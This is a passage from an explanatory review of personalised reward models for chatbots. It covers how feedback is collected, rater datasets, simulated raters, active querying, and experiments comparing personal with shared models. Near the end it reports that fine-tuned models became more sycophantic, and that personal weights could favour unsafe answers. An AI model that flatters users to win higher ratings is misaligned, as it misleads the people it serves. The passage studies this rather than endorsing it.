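A stricter condition is also sufficient and is easier to check. The users' weights must cover every direction, including those that never change a decision. With six features, this takes at least six people. Six people with weights of (1, 1), (2, 2), (−1, −1) and so on for length and formality would not cover even those two features, because each person weights them equally. As with the raters who all liked accurate, short answers, the system would serve all six people well but fail a newcomer with different preferences, in this case someone who wants long, informal answers.

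The theorem doesn't cover that newcomer, because everyone in Kang's model gives feedback from the start. It also assumes that the linear model is exactly right and that each user's best answer beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin. These assumptions may explain much of the fast rate, since Kang derives a similar rate from them for learning from a fixed data set, without using the diversity condition. If no current user's choices can distinguish two versions of the features, both versions give every current user the same best answer. Diversity among raters therefore seems to matter most for people who join later.

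The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a few answers are enough. Kang simulated ten users over 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices each. Regret levelled off within the first half of the run, but that half is about 20,000 choices per user, and no real person would make that many.

A taste doesn't have to be as common among the raters as among the eventual users. Barreto and colleagues trained RFM on populations of raters who were more or less likely than the new users to like each feature. The mismatch reduced accuracy for both RFM and the shared model, but much more for the shared model. The shared model goes wrong when the users' average taste differs from the raters', whereas RFM mainly needs some raters who care about each feature and disagree about it.

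## Why is personal feedback hard to collect, and what lowers the burden?

Most chatbot users give feedback far fewer than ten or twenty times. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who regularly used the company's coding assistant. Each of the assistant's answers had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The developers sent about 36,000 messages but pressed the buttons about 200 times, or roughly one rating for every two people.

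People rate more when rating is the purpose of the site, but few rate enough to be modeled individually. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, examined a public set of votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) in which only 115 of 13,383 users had voted at least 25 times. As with Cobot, a developer who relied on such votes could model almost no one but a few enthusiasts.

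Paid raters give more answers, but they get tired. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports on three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. Their runs of identical labels averaged about 1.4 or 1.5 texts at first, and 1.7 to 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Their agreement with one another fell most steeply in the later batches, where long runs became more common. This suggests they were paying less attention, though runs would also get longer if the later batches happened to contain more texts with the same sentiment.

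Tiredness is a particular problem for personal models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state distort the labels and, through them, the reward model. If a tired rater starts picking whichever answer is quicker to read, a personal model will learn a preference for short answers.

### Data sets that identify the raters

To learn the common features, developers need data that show who gave each piece of feedback, and few public data sets do. The best known is PRISM, which *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced. Its 1,500 participants filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. They then wrote their own prompts, scored up to four models' answers on a slider, and continued the conversation with the model they had scored highest. The data set contains 8,011 conversations and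 68,371 scored answers.

PRISM has two gaps that matter for personal models. Because people wrote their own prompts, it has no pairs of answers that several people judged. If one person likes a long answer about tax and another likes a short one about grief, the difference may come from the people or from the questions. The researchers also told the models to keep answers under 50 words, partly to reduce the participants' work. PRISM therefore contains little information about preferences for length, the most common source of disagreement in the data sets described earlier.

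*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a data set that fills the first gap. Its raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and they chose among four answers each time. The table compares it with PRISM and with HH, an older data set from Anthropic.

| Data set | Raters | Choices | Median choices per rater | Raters per prompt |
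|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | Unknown, as the data do not identify raters | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Sixty-seven choices are enough to fit a small personal model and hold some out to test it. But the people who made them earned $28 to $90 an hour, so we can't infer from this how much feedback ordinary users would give.

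Raters can reveal a preference only if the answers they compare differ on it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four answers the rater sees are secular, the rater's choice can't show this difference.

The researchers tested 21 language models on everyday prompts. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, although many of the 15,000 people they surveyed preferred such answers. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. Community Alignment used this method for three of the four answers at the start of each conversation. The method adds no work for raters, and they spend less time choosing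 between near-identical answers.

### Can simulated raters stand in for people?

Shenfeld and colleagues needed several opinions on each pair in PRISM, so they used language models to simulate the participants. Simulated raters are cheap and don't tire, but they are useful for personal models only if their ratings differ in the ways real people's do.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 PRISM participants who came back two years later. Each person talked with four models side by side about up to four topics and ranked the models. The researchers then had GPT-4o simulate each participant based on their demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and wishes.

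| Who picks the person's favourite model | How often the pick is right |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 32% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40% |
| The person's own scores, compared with their ranking | 69% |

People were not perfectly consistent, but GPT-4o fell well short of their consistency. Averaged over everyone, however, its rankings of the four models almost exactly matched the human rankings (a correlation of at least 0.98). A simulation can match people on average while getting most individuals wrong, so a good average result is weak evidence that simulated raters suit a personal model.

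GPT-4o also behaved differently from people. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model in the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, compared with 24% and 29% for people. The messages it wrote while simulating different users were much more alike than real users' messages, and it avoided subjects that real participants raised, such as abortion. Features learned from simulated raters could miss whatever the simulation leaves out.

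GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues note that more advanced simulators exist. Even crude simulations can help fit the part of the model that users share, as PReF's test with volunteers showed, but they are much less suitable for replacing a particular user's own answers.

### Privacy

The column that makes personal models possible also makes the data more sensitive. PRISM replaces names with pseudonyms, but it links every rating to a detailed profile, and it asked participants to discuss their values and controversial subjects. Someone who already knew a participant's age, country and job might recognise their record and read the rest. The link can also last for years. Kirk and colleagues connected returning participants, with their consent, to ratings they had given two years earlier.

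How much people mind personalisation depends on how the system learns about them. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how useful and comfortable they found six methods of personalisation, and how much control each left them. Methods that rely on what users deliberately tell the system averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences without asking. Participants most favoured stating their preferences and rating answers, and least favoured the use of psychological traits or physical responses. This suggests that few users would welcome a system that guessed their feedback style from their personality, even if its guesses were better than those in CHARM.

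### Answers with no stable preference behind them

A person may answer a question without having had a preference beforehand. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish two forms of this in their 2026 position paper. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. It contains some information about them, but they may answer differently when something else comes to mind.

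The researchers looked for people in PRISM who had scored very similar prompts and answers more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. For the median person, 56% of pairs differed by that much. Most of the pairs must therefore have come from a minority of more consistent people, so the 20% understates how inconsistent the typical participant was.

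In 44 of these cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

These cases somewhat overstate the problem. Participants moved a slider without seeing the number, and they scored several answers together, so a greeting might have scored lower beside a better one. Comparisons avoid some of this, because a person whose scores drift can still pick the same winner. But people contradict themselves about winners too. In PRISM-X, the conversation a person scored highest was also their top-ranked one only 69% of the time, even though they gave both judgements in the same sitting.

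A non-attitude takes effort from the user and adds only noise to a personal model. One remedy is to let people say they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. Arena offers similar options, and Fradkin and colleagues report that 17% of its votes were ties and 15% rejected both answers. If Arena had forced a choice, almost a third of its votes would have recorded a winner the voter had not wanted to name.

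### How fast do old answers lose value?

Even a real preference may change over time, but most participants who returned to a study by Kirk and colleagues after two years still agreed with what they had written. Shown their 2023 descriptions of how AI should behave, 92% said the description still fitted, although the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Nearly half edited their description, mostly in small ways.

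This suggests that broad wishes change slowly, though people easily agree with their own past statements, and those who came back may have steadier wishes than those who didn't. It is also weak evidence about particular choices, since someone can go on wanting "clear, honest answers" while coming to prefer much shorter ones.

A system can allow for change by giving old answers less weight, but this limits its precision. If each new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, the weighted average is never more precise than a plain average of 39 answers, however many the user gives. A faster discount follows changes more closely but lowers this limit, to 19 answers at 10%. The user then has to keep answering questions to maintain the same precision.

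### Choosing the next question

If users will answer only a few questions, the system should choose informative ones. This is active querying, and PReF does it by looking for the pair of answers whose outcome is most uncertain because the user's weights are uncertain. It repeats these steps:

1. It fits the user's weights to her answers so far, with a penalty on large weights.
2. It calculates how much those answers reveal about each combination of weights:

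   H = I + Σ p(1−p)·d·dᵀ.

A system can choose each new question by finding where its model of a user's preferences is most uncertain. It first computes the matrix H = I + Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ, summing over her past questions. For each question, d lists the differences between the two answers' feature scores, and p is the fitted probability of the choice she made. The identity matrix I comes from the penalty, here with a strength of 1. For a possible new pair with feature differences d, the uncertainty is √(dᵀH⁻¹d), which is roughly the standard error of the predicted reward difference. Among all differences of the same size, the system finds the one with the greatest uncertainty, which is the eigenvector of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue. It then has a language model write two answers that differ in this way, and asks her to choose.

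Suppose a user has answered ten questions about pairs that differ by 1 in length and in nothing else, and picked the shorter answer eight times. The system's uncertainty is 0.57 for another such pair and 1.00 for a pair that differs by 1 in formality, so it asks about formality. If she then picks the more formal answer five times out of ten, the system still predicts 50% for the next such pair, but its uncertainty has fallen to 0.53, below the 0.57 for length, so it goes back to asking about length. A rule that chose questions with predictions near 50% would keep asking about formality, despite good evidence that she doesn't care about it.

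In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. However, the users in these tests were simulated, and the study with volunteers did not compare chosen questions with random ones. Real people may find the chosen pairs odd, because the system writes them to differ along a learned feature that may have no clear meaning. People who have no view about such a pair may answer anyway, giving a non-attitude. The questions also cover only features the system already has, so they can't reveal tastes that those features miss.

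Another option is to ask for feedback during ordinary use. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulations, the user writes a real prompt and chooses between two answers, one from the model that currently seems best for her and one from another model picked at random. Ten choices closed 29% of the gap between knowing only the average user's tastes and knowing hers exactly, half as much as 40 choices did. These questions are less carefully chosen than PReF's, but the user gets a useful answer each time.

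### Adding answers that nobody has judged

Language models can write any number of answers, but users' judgements of them are scarce. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore supplements each user's few choices with a large pool of answers without preference labels. The method first trains a personal reward model on the labelled comparisons, then uses it to guess which answers in the pool each user would like, and trains again with those guesses as extra data.

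A comparison constrains only the difference between two answers' scores. Suppose the model gives a user's chosen and rejected answers scores of 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the answer she rejected on the first prompt scores far above the one she chose on the second, so no single cut-off can separate answers she likes from answers she doesn't. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the average of each pair's scores towards zero. In this example, both pairs would become 0.5 and −0.5, and a cut-off of zero would work.

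For each user, the method next fits a rising curve that converts an answer's score into the chance that a score like this belongs to a chosen answer. With a threshold of 80%, it labels an unjudged answer "liked" if this chance is above 80% and "disliked" if it is below 20%, and it ignores answers in between. The same answer can get different labels for different users. The method then retrains the reward model from scratch and repeats the labelling.

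Xu and colleagues tested several methods on four data sets, and PerSPL had the highest average accuracy on all four. For 19 new Arena users with 12 labelled choices each, it predicted 81.0% of their other choices correctly, compared with 78.4% for LoRe, the next best. For new people in the Reddit data, its lead over MRM was less than one percentage point.

Xu and colleagues compared PerSPL with the same model trained without the unjudged answers, using two data sets with two settings each. Adding the unjudged answers raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points for users in the training data and by 0 to 0.6 points for new users. Without the penalty on average scores, adding them lowered accuracy for the training users by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

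In a further test with simulated users, the researchers reversed 20% of the labels. The unjudged answers then added 3.2 points when they came from the same language models as the labelled answers, and 0.7 points when they came from different models. Unjudged answers may therefore help most when they resemble the labelled ones and the labels are unreliable.

These gains are small because the guesses come from what the model has already learned about the user. If it learned her tastes incorrectly from her few choices, its guesses will tend to repeat the error. PerSPL can make better use of existing answers, but every new user still has to supply some.

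### Signals people give anyway

Users who never press a rating button still give feedback without being asked, such as when a developer writes "this doesn't work." Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of each message that followed an answer. It found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of all messages, 13 times as many as had a rating. Developers averaged about eight signals each in nine weeks, compared with half a rating.

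The signals are less precise than ratings. The automatic labels matched human judgements of sentiment 75% of the time in a sample with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative messages. About seven in eight signals were negative, and a complaint shows that something was wrong but often not what the user would have preferred. A complaint may also have causes other than the answer's quality. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines two possibilities, poorly written prompts and a model's refusal to help, and its title calls such feedback "noisy as a learning signal".

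Behaviour without words is even weaker evidence of what a person prefers. In PRISM-X, the model that a person wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they judged best only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. People may write more because they enjoy a conversation or because they have to keep correcting the model. Implicit signals are probably most useful for detecting when a user has become dissatisfied, so that the system can ask for explicit feedback then.

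### Letting users say what they want

A user can also describe her preferences in a sentence or two, which takes a minute. PRISM-X participants found this method among the most acceptable, and two years later most of them still agreed with their descriptions.

The description may leave out a lot, though. Shenfeld and colleagues gave a language model the instructions that PRISM participants had written for themselves. Simulated versions of those participants preferred the resulting responses to ordinary ones 62% of the time, compared with 77% for PReF after five answers from each user. In PRISM-X, real participants picked the first responses of models given their demographic details, with or without a written summary of their preferences, 18% of the time. They picked those of the same kind of model without personal information 22% of the time. Much of this gap arose because the personalised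 responses were shorter. The models were also small and may follow such instructions poorly.

Instructions can work well if they are accurate. Fradkin and colleagues turned simulated users' tastes into at most four instructions, such as a preference for concise answers or for tables. They estimated that users would prefer the resulting answers 68% of the time. When the system first had to learn the tastes from 40 choices, it kept 63% of the gain. A real user may not know her own tastes that well, and "I like short answers" doesn't show how much detail she would give up for brevity. Her description could still give the system a first estimate, and comparisons could then show how she weighs the trade-offs.

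### Keeping the weights on the user's device

Keeping a user's weights on their own device helps more with privacy than with effort. A linear model has few personal weights, about six per user in PReF and two to five in PerSPL. A phone could store these weights and the feedback they are fitted to, and do the fitting itself. PReF's feature network has half a billion parameters, so a recent phone could probably run that too. The server would send several candidate responses, and the phone would show the one with the highest personal score.

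The size of the models suggests this arrangement is possible, but these papers do not test it. Each reply would take more computation, because the server has to generate several candidates to show one. The server would also still receive the prompts, and if the user's next message revealed which candidate the phone had picked, the server could gradually infer her weights. The developer would lose the user's answers as training data, and also the easiest way to notice that the common features don't fit her.

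## Do personal models beat a shared model?

A fair test compares a personal model with a shared model trained on the same data, because almost any extra training or rewriting might improve on a chatbot's default answers. Few experiments with real people include this comparison. Kang calls the evidence so far mixed, and much of the conflict comes from differences in data and baselines.

### Personalised answers against default ones

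Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in technical fields at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts with two answers apiece, and picked the better answer or neither. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 comparisons and was tested on the last 15. The volunteers did not know about this split.

Each test pair contained GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised one. To make the personalised answer, the system rewrote the default many times in randomly chosen styles, such as formal and humorous, and picked the rewrite that scored highest under the volunteer's weights. The personalised answers won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

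If all 420 test choices had been independent, that interval would have been about half as wide. The extra width suggests that the volunteers differed a good deal. In a breakdown of 25 participants, some preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the features, which came from only seven qualities such as length, humour and politeness, may have missed what the indifferent participants cared about.

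The experiment can't show how much of the 67% came from personalization. Volunteers may have preferred the rewrites because they were second drafts, or because they suited tastes that people with such similar backgrounds share. If most of them liked confident answers, for instance, one confident rewrite for everybody might have won nearly as often. The researchers could have measured this by also showing each volunteer some rewrites chosen for the average volunteer.

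*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) leaves open whether personal models beat a shared one. It reports that people preferred an assistant's personalised reply to a non-personal one in 62% of comparisons. But they also tended to prefer replies that asked before taking action, so a shared assistant that always asked might have won many of the same comparisons.

### Adding a shared model

Kirk and colleagues included the missing comparison in PRISM-X. They fine-tuned two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the PRISM ratings. Both copies learned by direct preference optimisation, which makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely without using a reward model. One copy learned from everyone's pooled ratings. The other also learned a short code for each person, which the system places before the prompt. Each code is a weighted mixture of components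 common to all users, much as a personal reward is a weighted sum of common features.

The 530 returning participants compared these two models with the original one and with a model that had a written description of the user in its prompt. They did not know which was which.

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating out of 100, relative to the original | Weekly price people would pay, relative to the original |
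|---|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Shared fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Based on the odds from their first choices, people would pick the personal model over the original 59% of the time, the shared model over the original 57% of the time, and the personal model over the shared one 53% of the time. About three-quarters of the gain in ratings came from training on varied human feedback. Without the shared model for comparison, that part of the gain would also have looked like a benefit of personalisation.

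The remaining difference is small and uncertain. For first choices, it was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054). After full conversations, the two fine-tuned models did not differ significantly in their chances of ranking first, although the personal model's average rating was 1.46 points higher (p = 0.035).

When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for answer length, the personal model kept a significant lead over the original, and its lead shrank less than the shared model's. The adjustment matters because both fine-tuned models wrote longer first answers than the original, and each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being the first choice by 1.57.

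PRISM-X may also understate how well personal models can work, because the PRISM data include few choices per person, all among short answers. But real users often give even less feedback, so the result is a reasonable guide to what a developer could expect from similar data.

These experiments all concern what people want. There is even less evidence for fitting a personal β, because the seven-person study described earlier did not compare personal β values with a shared β fitted to everyone.

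### Real choices that favour the shared model

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, retrained several published methods on the same small language models and compared them with a shared reward model. They used three datasets of real people's choices or writing. The Reddit summaries dataset includes 31 new people with 100 choices each, and PRISM includes 139 with about 15 each. The third, Pref-LaMP, includes 126 new people, all researchers, with about 49 pairs of titles each. Each pair contains the title a researcher gave their own paper and the title of a similar paper. The table shows how often each model picked the right answer for new people.

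| Model | Reddit summaries | PRISM | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 73.7% | 77.9% | 85.0% |
| PAL | 87.0% | 70.7% | 53.8% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 66.0% | 65.6% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 74.3% | 51.5% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 68.4% | 43.6% |
| A small separate network per person | 76.8% | 52.8% | 65.3% |

The shared model beat every personal model on PRISM, although its margin of error overlaps with PReF's. On Reddit summaries, PAL and LoRe were well ahead of the shared model. On paper titles, the shared model tied at 85.0% with a variant of LoRe that alternates between training the features and training the weights. The other personal methods did far worse.

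The paper titles are a poor test of personal taste, though, because the rejected title belongs to another paper. A model can often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract, without any information about the author. The PRISM result is a more serious concern for personal models, but PRISM has few answers per person and lacks the overlapping judgements that PReF relies on for its starting point.

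Whether personal models appear to win also depends heavily on the choice of shared model. Rezk and colleagues tried a second shared model that averages its score over the whole answer instead of taking it at the end. It was right only 62.1% of the time on PRISM, and PAL, LoRe, PReF and VPL would all have looked successful against it. Rezk and colleagues blame the conflict with earlier papers partly on missing non-personal baselines and on published code that does not reproduce the reported results.

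### From picking answers to writing them

A model that predicts a person's choices well may still be a poor guide for writing new answers. Rezk and colleagues tested this with reward-guided decoding, in which a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each likely next token, the system computes

score = log(probability of the token) + λ × (personal reward),

and picks the token with the highest score. The number λ sets how far the reward can pull the text away from what the language model would otherwise write.

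On the Reddit summaries, LoRe's combined score was higher for the summary the person chose about 81% of the time. The language model's own probabilities were higher for the chosen summary 62% to 65% of the time, and the other personal methods that could be tested this way did worse. PAL, the most accurate method at predicting choices, does not support this kind of decoding.

Rezk and colleagues compared generated paper titles with the authors' own titles. With a language model of 7 billion parameters, putting examples of the author's preferences in the prompt gave about 3 points more word overlap than using the best personal reward model. They recommend this simpler method for all but the smallest language models.

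The winning method is also personal, because its examples come from the author, so the result is evidence against personal reward models more than against personalisation. Some of the gain may not come from personalisation, since anyone's examples would show the model what a paper title looks like. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a small ranking network that used each person's past interactions matched personal reward models without needing preference labels from that person.

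Rezk and colleagues also show that a common test, using each reward model to score the titles it helped write, can mislead. The shared reward model scored its guided titles above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although the guided titles were hardly closer to the real ones. Researchers who use one model both to guide answers and to score them can therefore report a large gain that no user would notice.

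### Simulated users

Personal models look better when the users are simulated. PReF's answers won about 10 percentage points more often than those from a shared reward model when the users were based on PRISM profiles, and over 25 points more often when each user had two traits.

Barreto and colleagues found that their RFM predicted simulated users' choices better than a shared model did. They also used both models to select answers. For each prompt, two language models wrote 20 candidates each, and RFM and the shared model each picked one. The pick that scored higher under the simulated user's true reward function won. RFM won more often, and its lead grew with the number of candidates.

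In a harder test, Barreto and colleagues used public reward models in place of users. Each had learned from many people's pooled preferences, so it represented a group more than a person. The researchers trained RFM on all but one of these stand-ins, then gave it 50 choices from the one left out. In most cases RFM matched or significantly beat the shared model.

However, they had first removed every pair on which two or fewer stand-ins disagreed with the majority. In the data set with eight stand-ins, this leaves only pairs that split them 5–3 or 4–4, so a single answer for everyone can suit at most five of the eight, or 62.5%. The test shows RFM's gain when people disagree, and the gain on ordinary prompts would be smaller. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real individuals, because pooling smooths out differences within each group. PRISM-X gives little support for this,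 although it tested a different method.

### Disagreement sets the possible gain

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three data sets that differ in how much the users disagree.

| Data set | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | How often the majority's choice matches a user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated, with opposing tastes | 100% | 51% to 59% |
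| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 33% to 93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 real raters | 49% | 81% to 87% |

Personal models gained most on P-SOUPS, whose creators built in opposite tastes for expertise, detail and style. On the data from real raters, nearly all methods, including the shared model, performed about equally well. Dong and colleagues explain this by the "room for personalization", the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the person's own consistency. If the shared model predicts 81% to 87% of a rater's choices, and the rater's inconsistency limits any model to 90%, a perfect personal model can gain only 3 to 9 percentage points.

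The amount of data also helps explain the conflicting results. Dong and colleagues had thousands of comparisons per user, which was enough for separate models for each user to rank second overall. The best method, which also learned from other users, improved on separate models by up to 6%. In Rezk and colleagues' tests on PRISM, with about 15 choices per new user, separate networks barely beat guessing.

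Simulated preferences can also match the method's assumptions too closely. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users followed, without error, the kind of rule RFM assumes. Even PReF's human volunteers judged rewrites that varied along the same seven qualities as its training data.

These explanations fit Kang's requirement that users' weights be varied enough, but varied weights can't help if users already agree on the best answer. The explanations fit the Reddit results only loosely. PAL and LoRe beat the shared model by 9 to 13 points in Rezk and colleagues' test, while Dong and colleagues saw little difference between methods and Cai and colleagues' MRM gained less than 2 points. The three teams selected different raters from the data and used different language models, so the possible gain from personalisation can vary even within one data set.

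### A benchmark where no model passed 76%

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question comes with a list of points the user wanted an answer to cover, based on needs the user had stated. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. The first counts as the user's preferred answer, although the user never saw either.

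Annotators checked the pairs and sent unsatisfactory answers back for rewriting. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the preferred answers about 4.9 for covering the user's points and the other answers about 1.5. They rated both highly for general quality, but the preferred answers scored 0.4 to 0.7 higher for helpfulness, so a model could sometimes pick the preferred answer without knowing anything about the user.

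The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the preferred answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. It may have had an advantage because it had generated the answers. Given the user's list of points as well, it picked the preferred answer 98% to 99% of the time.

The main test gave the models no information about the user, so the 76% shows how accurate general judgement is without it, not the limit of personal models. Simply adding the user's past questions made general reward models less accurate. Using a second model to turn those questions into a predicted list of points restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

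Ma and colleagues also trained versions of VPL, PAL and other personal methods. None beat a plain Bradley–Terry model that used no information about the user and was right 69% to 71% of the time. But the benchmark had only one question per user, so the personal methods had no past choices to learn from. This makes it a poor test of how well they work as designed.

### Flattery and narrower views

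Anything a user prefers, including flattery, counts as a success in accuracy and win rates. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had a language model score the answers from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and 0.63 higher for acting like a friend. Among answers of the same length, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale, so the 0.50 increase would account for about 1.1 points.

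The increase is for the personal and shared fine-tuned models combined, so it does not show that personalising makes flattery worse. Personalising could still make it worse for some people. If half the users reward flattery and half dislike it, a shared model gets little net reward for flattery, but an accurate personal model will flatter the users who like it.

A longer study also found that several changes in how people interacted with AI came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some models used earlier conversations or a survey about the user, and others were not personalised. But five days is short, and the personalised models used information about people instead of reward functions fitted to their choices.

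The evidence that personalisation narrows users' views is weaker. Dong and colleagues warn that it could create filter bubbles, in which people mostly see views they already hold, and increase polarisation, but they did not measure either effect. The mechanism is plausible because a personal model can learn a preference for one political slant the same way it learns a preference for short answers.

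### Safety and unusual users

Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning, retrained it separately on each user's choices, and tested it on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after retraining on the simulated users' choices, but hardly changed after retraining on the Reddit raters' choices.

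The users' tastes in P-SOUPS concerned expertise, detail and style, so the model probably lost some of its earlier training instead of learning that users wanted unsafe answers. The test also measured how a reward model scores answers, not what a chatbot would write. RFM and PReF don't retrain the whole model for each user, but a user's weights could still favour an unsafe answer that matches their tastes.

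Unusual users have the most to gain from personal models, but may not get the full benefit. One of the eight stand-ins for users in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. Dong and colleagues found that the shared model did not work for this user, while a separate model worked well. The method with the best average accuracy, which learned partly from the other users, worked only partly for this one.

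Personalization may also make answers worse for people who give little feedback. In the benchmark *UXBench Pro* (2026), answers written using a profile of the user won 62.8% of comparisons with ordinary answers for expressive users, but 39.5% for silent users. Chatbots that shortened their answers more when given a profile tended to do worse, as the models with a description in the prompt did in PRISM-X.

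### Personalising within common limits

Gârbacea proposes personalising style while keeping accuracy and protection of third parties the same for everyone. That would address some of these drawbacks. How well it works depends on how the developer builds the part shared by all users.

Suppose the developer gives a safety feature a weight of 3 for every user, and a safe answer scores 1 higher on it than an unsafe one. This gives the safe answer a 3-point advantage, but if the user's personal features favor the unsafe answer by 4 points, the unsafe answer wins by 1. A fixed weight therefore makes unsafe answers less likely but does not rule them out. A stricter system would first discard any candidate that fails a shared safety check, then let the personal model choose among the rest. The user's tastes could then never outweigh the check, though the check could make mistakes.

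Flattery is harder to limit this way because it is partly a matter of tone, which Gârbacea would leave to the user. A developer could set a common limit, but would have to decide how much warmth counts as flattery. Other limits, such as a common rule on hateful language, raise the same difficulty because they impose one threshold on people who set different ones. If the developer sets that threshold by pooling ratings, it can again fail to reflect the minority views that a personal model was meant to represent.
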